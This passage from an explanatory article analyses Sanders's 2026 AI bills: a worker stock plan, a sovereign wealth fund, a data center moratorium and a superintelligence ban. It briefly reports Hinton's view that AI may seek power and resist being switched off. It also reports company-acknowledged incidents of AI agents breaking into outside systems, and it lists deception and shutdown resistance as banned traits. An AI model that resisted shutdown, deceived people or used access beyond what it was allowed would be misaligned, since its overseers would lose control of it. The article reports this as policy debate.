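A shorter week doesn't help someone who has lost their job, and higher wages do little if machines generate most of the income. So Sanders also wants workers to own company stock. His staff proposed that large companies give at least 20% of their stock to worker-owned funds over ten years, and pay severance in stock to anyone they lay off because of AI. The staff did not say how big a company must be to count as large.

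How much this would help depends on where someone works. At a hypothetical retailer worth $50 billion with 500,000 employees, each worker's share of the 20% stake would be worth $20,000 and, at a 2% dividend, pay $400 a year. At an AI developer worth $500 billion with 5,000 employees, the same rule would give each worker $20 million in stock. The people who build the technology would become rich, while a call center worker whose employer buys it would get very little. The severance rule would help some laid-off workers, but not people who never get hired.

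Workers at large companies would also elect at least 45% of the directors. The staff compared this to Germany, where workers at the largest companies elect half of the supervisory board, the body that oversees management. Worker directors would learn early about plans to automate and could bargain over them. They might protect existing jobs at the expense of customers and future employees, but with 45% of the seats they could not block a plan on their own.

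### A public stake in AI companies

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on June 18, 2026, deals with the unfairness between workplaces by making the whole public an owner. It would impose a tax that companies pay in stock. The tax would cover businesses with more than $200 million a year in receipts from large AI models, AI data centers, the computing equipment inside them or advanced robots. Each business would issue new shares to the Treasury until the government owned half of it. In *An End to AI Competition?*, the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100, so someone who had owned 10% of it would now own 5%. The tax would also apply to later share issues so that the public's half would not shrink.

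Companies with other businesses, such as Google and Amazon, would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. That is very little time to divide a company, and it is not obvious how to separate AI from products that already use it, such as a search engine.

A fund would hold the shares, and a seven-member commission would vote them and choose directors for each company's board. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists that the Senate majority leader and the House speaker draw up. Their job would be to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors they choose could put these goals ahead of profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

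The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimated in June that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so the payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 343 million Americans. A family of four would get around $4,000 a year. One person's check would replace about one week's wages for the worker in the earlier example, who earns $1,000 a week. The bill does not guarantee the checks. Congress would have to approve the spending and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead.

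The main problem with the arithmetic is the source of the $350 billion, which Sanders said would be dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. That is more than the $670 billion that Sanders said four of the biggest firms planned to spend on data centers in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable when he introduced the bill. *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) reports that when asked about this, Sanders answered, "We will see what happens", and pointed out that the public would get the stock for free.

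The fund could sell shares instead. Roll Call reported that the bill forbids this, but the text only says that payouts may not require a sale. Law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose proposal the bill is based on, expect regular sales in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* and think the stake is big enough for the public to keep its influence. But if the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its 50% stake would shrink to about 30% in ten years, so Sanders would have to give up some control to pay for the checks.

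Government control of the companies could also reduce the payments. The $7 trillion estimate uses stock prices from before the government took half of each company and appointed directors who can put other goals ahead of profit. Investors would surely pay less for the shares after that. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* adds that it is strange to count on a $7 trillion fund while trying to stop the construction of data centers. Every trillion dollars off the fund's value would take about $146 off each person's payment. Sanders can reasonably answer that he wants the public to be able to slow AI down and that the money is only part of the purpose. But then he should not advertise $1,000 a year as though slowing AI down would have no effect on the payments.

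The American Action Forum's more serious objection is that one commission would have the power to vote half the shares of every major AI company, including direct competitors. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating the companies, but that rule would be hard to enforce because the directors would all be pursuing the same goals. Companies might also compete for favor in Washington instead of for customers. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the commission would be independent, like the Federal Reserve. No more than four members could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for misconduct or poor performance. That protection may be weak, since Sanders's own staff complained in their report that Trump had illegally fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board, another independent agency.

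Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that a tax paid in stock is legal, citing a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. A tax of half a company's stock is much larger, and the companies would almost certainly sue.

Giving the public a stake in AI companies has support well beyond the left. Fortune (2026) describes a June 2026 survey in which about seven in ten Americans favored making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Sam Altman met Sanders that month and told him the public should own some equity, but not 50%. Trump has talked about public stakes too, and Vice President JD Vance said Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that the voluntary deals Trump and Altman have discussed would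 probably give the public no voting rights and could let companies buy their way out of regulation.

Sanders's version had much less support, with no cosponsors when he introduced it. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share Bernie Sanders's worry about billionaires controlling AI but think there are better ways to address it than taking stock. Amodei has suggested funding income support through taxes on AI companies or higher capital gains taxes. These taxes would raise money without putting the government in charge of half the industry, but they would not give the public the veto that Bernie Sanders wants.

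### The unions

Organized labor is Sanders's strongest ally on AI. In April 2026 the heads of the AFL-CIO (the main US union federation), the United Auto Workers and the two big teachers' unions joined him at a press conference to warn about job losses (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*). The AFL-CIO, the auto workers and several other unions have also endorsed the 32-hour week.

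His staff think workers will share in the gains from AI only if they have more bargaining power. Their remaining proposals include easier union elections, the repeal of laws that restrict strikes, a $17 minimum wage, wider overtime rights, paid leave, guaranteed pensions, better unemployment insurance, notice of layoffs due to automation, loans for worker-owned businesses and a ban on stock buybacks.

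Unions have already won some protection without new laws. Dockworkers have contracts that limit job losses from automation, actors have restricted the use of their commercials to train AI, and video game testers at a Microsoft subsidiary have an agreement that AI should assist them without harming them. Such agreements can address the details of a particular job, which a national tax cannot. But by the staff's count, only 9% of American workers belonged to a union in 2024. Contracts also mainly protect people who already have jobs, while the clearest warning sign in the payroll data is that employers are hiring fewer young people.

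## What does Sanders fear from superintelligence, and what would his bills do?

Sanders's worker proposals assume that companies will build AI, but two of his other bills would slow or stop them. One would halt construction of AI data centers, and the other would ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced models. Job loss is one of his reasons, but his main reason now is that people could lose control of AI.

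### How he came to fear a loss of control

In a July 2025 interview, three months before his staff's jobs report, Sanders said some very knowledgeable people feared that humans would be unable to control AI. He called this the doomsday scenario but did not present the fear as his own.

That November he discussed it on stage at Georgetown University in Washington with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Sanders asked most of the questions. Hinton said that people who lost their jobs to AI would have no other work to move to, because a machine as capable as a person could do their next job too. Since leaving Google in 2023, Hinton has also often argued that an AI system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on and gains more power, so it may learn to seek both even if nobody asked it to. In his view, a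 system much smarter than people might persuade them not to turn it off.

Hinton puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent, a figure Sanders later wrote into a bill. The figure is Hinton's judgment, and other leading researchers, such as Yann LeCun, think the danger is far smaller. Sanders's case for stricter rules doesn't depend on Hinton being right, because even a 1 percent chance of extinction would justify much stricter rules than the US has now, although it wouldn't show that a ban is the best rule.

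In his Guardian column that December, Sanders listed loss of control alongside jobs, privacy and war. By August 2026 it was his main concern, and he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause. Around that time, all three companies acknowledged incidents in which their AI agents had broken into outside systems. These incidents are good evidence that companies cannot reliably contain their current AI. They are weaker evidence that a future system would try to seize power, but a more capable system would presumably be harder to contain.

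According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, Meta and OpenAI also said in 2025 that they would halt development if they could not operate their technology safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Each company decides for itself when it has reached that point, so the promises are hard to enforce. On September 3, the day Sanders announced his proposed ban, OpenAI released a model that its president said could count as artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals human reasoning. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

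On December 2, 2026, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". He complained that Congress was letting companies deploy, "without even the most basic safeguards", a product that experts say could kill everyone (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). Under a 1976 law, the president declares national emergencies, so his speech gave the government no new powers.

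### A halt to new data centers

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their data center moratorium on March 25, 2026. It would pause construction of new AI data centers and upgrades to existing ones, including projects already under way. Data centers already operating could keep running.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers a site if it meets either of two tests:

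- Its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define.
- It can draw more than 20 megawatts, about as much power as 16,000 American homes use on average, and it either has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers.

The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met certain conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before their release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise anyone's electricity bill, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them.

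These conditions make up most of Sanders's AI program. The moratorium would give him leverage, because companies that now lobby against regulation would need Congress to pass some before they could build again. But some of the conditions are close to impossible to meet. No law can ensure that a large new user of electricity never raises anyone's power bill, and a policy that prevented all job displacement would rule out much of what companies buy AI for. In practice, the conditions would matter less than the votes in Congress, since any later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting them.

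Enforcement looks weak for such a sweeping bill. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine for a company that keeps building.

One objection is that companies would build abroad instead. To try to prevent this, the bill would require the Commerce Department to block sales of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers in any country without comparable laws. Since the required protections include union jobs and a local veto as well as safety reviews, probably no country would qualify at first, and Britain and Japan would lose access along with China. The rule would make moving abroad much harder for American companies, but it would also give every other country a strong reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers.

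The moratorium could also stop computing that has little to do with chatbots. The second test isn't limited to AI, so it would also cover large scientific supercomputers. El Capitan, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses to simulate nuclear weapons, has liquid cooling and draws around 30 megawatts. Read literally, the bill would forbid the government to upgrade it. Congress could exempt such machines, but it would have more trouble separating useful AI from dangerous AI, because the same data center can be used for both cancer research and training more powerful models.

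Sanders's reply is that Congress needs time. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that he told reporters he feared Congress was "totally unprepared" for the changes already happening. Needing time is a reasonable argument for a temporary halt, but an odd one for a halt with no deadline.

He has some public support. In a September 2025 poll by the climate news site Heatmap, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby, only slightly more than would oppose one. But people who object to the noise or the effect on their electricity bills may still be happy to have data centers built elsewhere, so local opposition is weak evidence of support for a national moratorium. Fear of superintelligence also seems widespread. In a survey that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64% of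 Americans said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever.

A halt on data center construction would only indirectly address the danger Sanders now worries about most. Developers could keep training stronger models in the data centers they already have, and better methods would let them do more with the same chips. His second bill deals with the models directly.

### What the superintelligence ban would do

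Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

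The first definition changed in the three weeks after the announcement. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That would have banned human-level AI, which several companies are openly trying to build. The later version requires a system to do better than humans, but how much it would ban still depends on which humans are used for comparison. Current models can beat an average adult on many written tests, but beating the best specialist in most fields is much harder.

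The ban would be permanent, which goes further than the 2025 statement by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others that Sanders quotes in his moratorium bill. They wanted a prohibition that could end once there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence was safe and strong public support for it. Under Sanders's ban, researchers who solved the control problem would still have to persuade Congress to change the law.

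A separate, temporary pause would apply to "advanced" AI, which the bill's official summary defines as any system trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Ten thousand of the best AI chips of 2023 could do that many in about a month, for around $14 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. Outside researchers think GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, passed this threshold, and the European Union uses the same one to identify models that may pose systemic risks. So the pause would cover many ordinary commercial models as well as the few most powerful ones, and more models would pass the threshold each year as chips get cheaper.

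Stan reports that the pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The president would therefore largely control how long the pause lasted. Even a president who disliked regulation would keep the whole industry paused by refusing to staff the department.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of scientific advisers would help write the rules. The department would also watch for dangerous abilities, supervise their removal, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

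People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could also face the "corporate death penalty", a common term for forced dissolution, according to their September 3 summary.

### Would it outlaw the AI people already use?

The part of the bill with the most immediate effect is its list of six "precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, and Roll Call identify five of them between them:

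- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- hacking into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth is probably the ability to resist being shut down, which Sanders's office singled out when it announced the bill.

Reason notes that the bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. It argues that current models already have the first, and the evidence for this is strong. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were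 improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research.

In their September press release, quoted by Reason, Sanders and Casar wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. They therefore can't consistently argue that doing a quarter of the work is not the same as automating the process. By their own account, the best current models have at least two of the six traits.

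Deception may be an even easier criterion to meet. A poker program that beat professional players in 2019 did so partly by bluffing, and almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked. Read literally, the criterion would also cover the work of safety researchers who train small models to deceive in order to learn how to detect deception.

If the leading models already have a forbidden trait, the permanent ban would apply to them from the first day and undermine the rest of the bill, because the department would have few advanced systems left to charter. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs, but the list of traits might take the most capable research models out of use. Some people who fear superintelligence would welcome that result, but Sanders and Casar have presented the bill as a ban on future machines and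 a temporary pause for present ones. They could bring the text closer to that description by setting a threshold for each trait, for example by banning systems that can do AI research without human direction rather than all systems that greatly speed it up.

Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Including it makes sense because hardly anyone would build an uncontrollable machine on purpose, so a law that punished only intentional violations would almost never apply. But developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Engineers could test for narrow, measurable traits and stay within the law, but traits as broad as these could put them at risk of prison for work that is now routine at every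 large AI company.

Some of those engineers support the bill anyway. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking only for himself, said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Their support shows that some people inside AI companies share the fear, although a few signatures don't show what most employees think. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also worries about superintelligence, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

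Sanders answers critics of the ban by saying it is better to be safe than sorry. That is a strong argument if the danger is extinction, because people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. But a delay would also harm people, such as patients who die before AI helps find a treatment. The argument also holds only if an American ban would make the world safer, which depends on what other countries do.

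### The race with China

Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and that the US was well ahead of China. Opponents of a pause worry that the US would lose this lead. Sanders rejects the idea that anyone can win. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) wrote that a superintelligence that escapes control "will be humanity's problem", whether Americans or Chinese built it.

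If Sanders is right about the danger, beating China to superintelligence would not protect Americans from it. But neither would stopping only American companies, because a Chinese company could build it a few years later. A domestic ban would delay the danger, and its lasting value would depend on an international agreement.

The bill would therefore require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad. The September 3 summary also lists export controls and coordination with allies. Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping. But the US pause would start without waiting for any of this. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause before there is an agreement. Sanders's moratorium bill quotes two industry leaders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and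 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, saying they would support slowing down if other countries did too.

Pausing first might show China that the US was serious, but it would also give China less reason to sign an agreement, since it could catch up while American companies waited. If Trump is right that the US lead is large, the US could pause for some months while it negotiated and still be ahead, but the bill sets no maximum length. A law that started the pause once both countries had agreed to inspections would avoid most of this problem. But either government could then block the pause by refusing to agree, which is presumably why Sanders doesn't want to wait.

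### The bills' chances in the next Congress

Neither bill has become law, and both will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce the superintelligence ban. Democrats will then control both chambers, but that does not give him a majority for the ban, because many Democrats want lighter rules. Ro Khanna, who shares much of his worry about AI, has called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. As chair of the HELP Committee, Sanders could not bring either bill to a vote, because the Senate sent both to the Commerce Committee.

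Even if every Democrat supports a bill, opponents in the Senate can usually block it if it lacks 60 votes. Trump could veto any bill that passed, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He has resisted calls for more oversight and told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The full ban is therefore very unlikely to become law before he leaves office in January 2029, unless an AI disaster changes many minds.

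In November, Casar called for a smaller measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He said it might even win some Republican votes. The bill would target the mechanism most likely to produce a sudden jump in abilities and leave most uses of AI alone. It also appeals to people outside Sanders's wing of politics. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), a physics professor calls full autonomy in this process "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

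Casar would still have to define what he wants to ban. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, but Reason found that the bill uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. A ban on any use of AI in AI research would stop work that companies do every day. It would be much easier to pass a ban that covers only research with no human involvement, but a company might comply by having one employee approve thousands of machine-made decisions.
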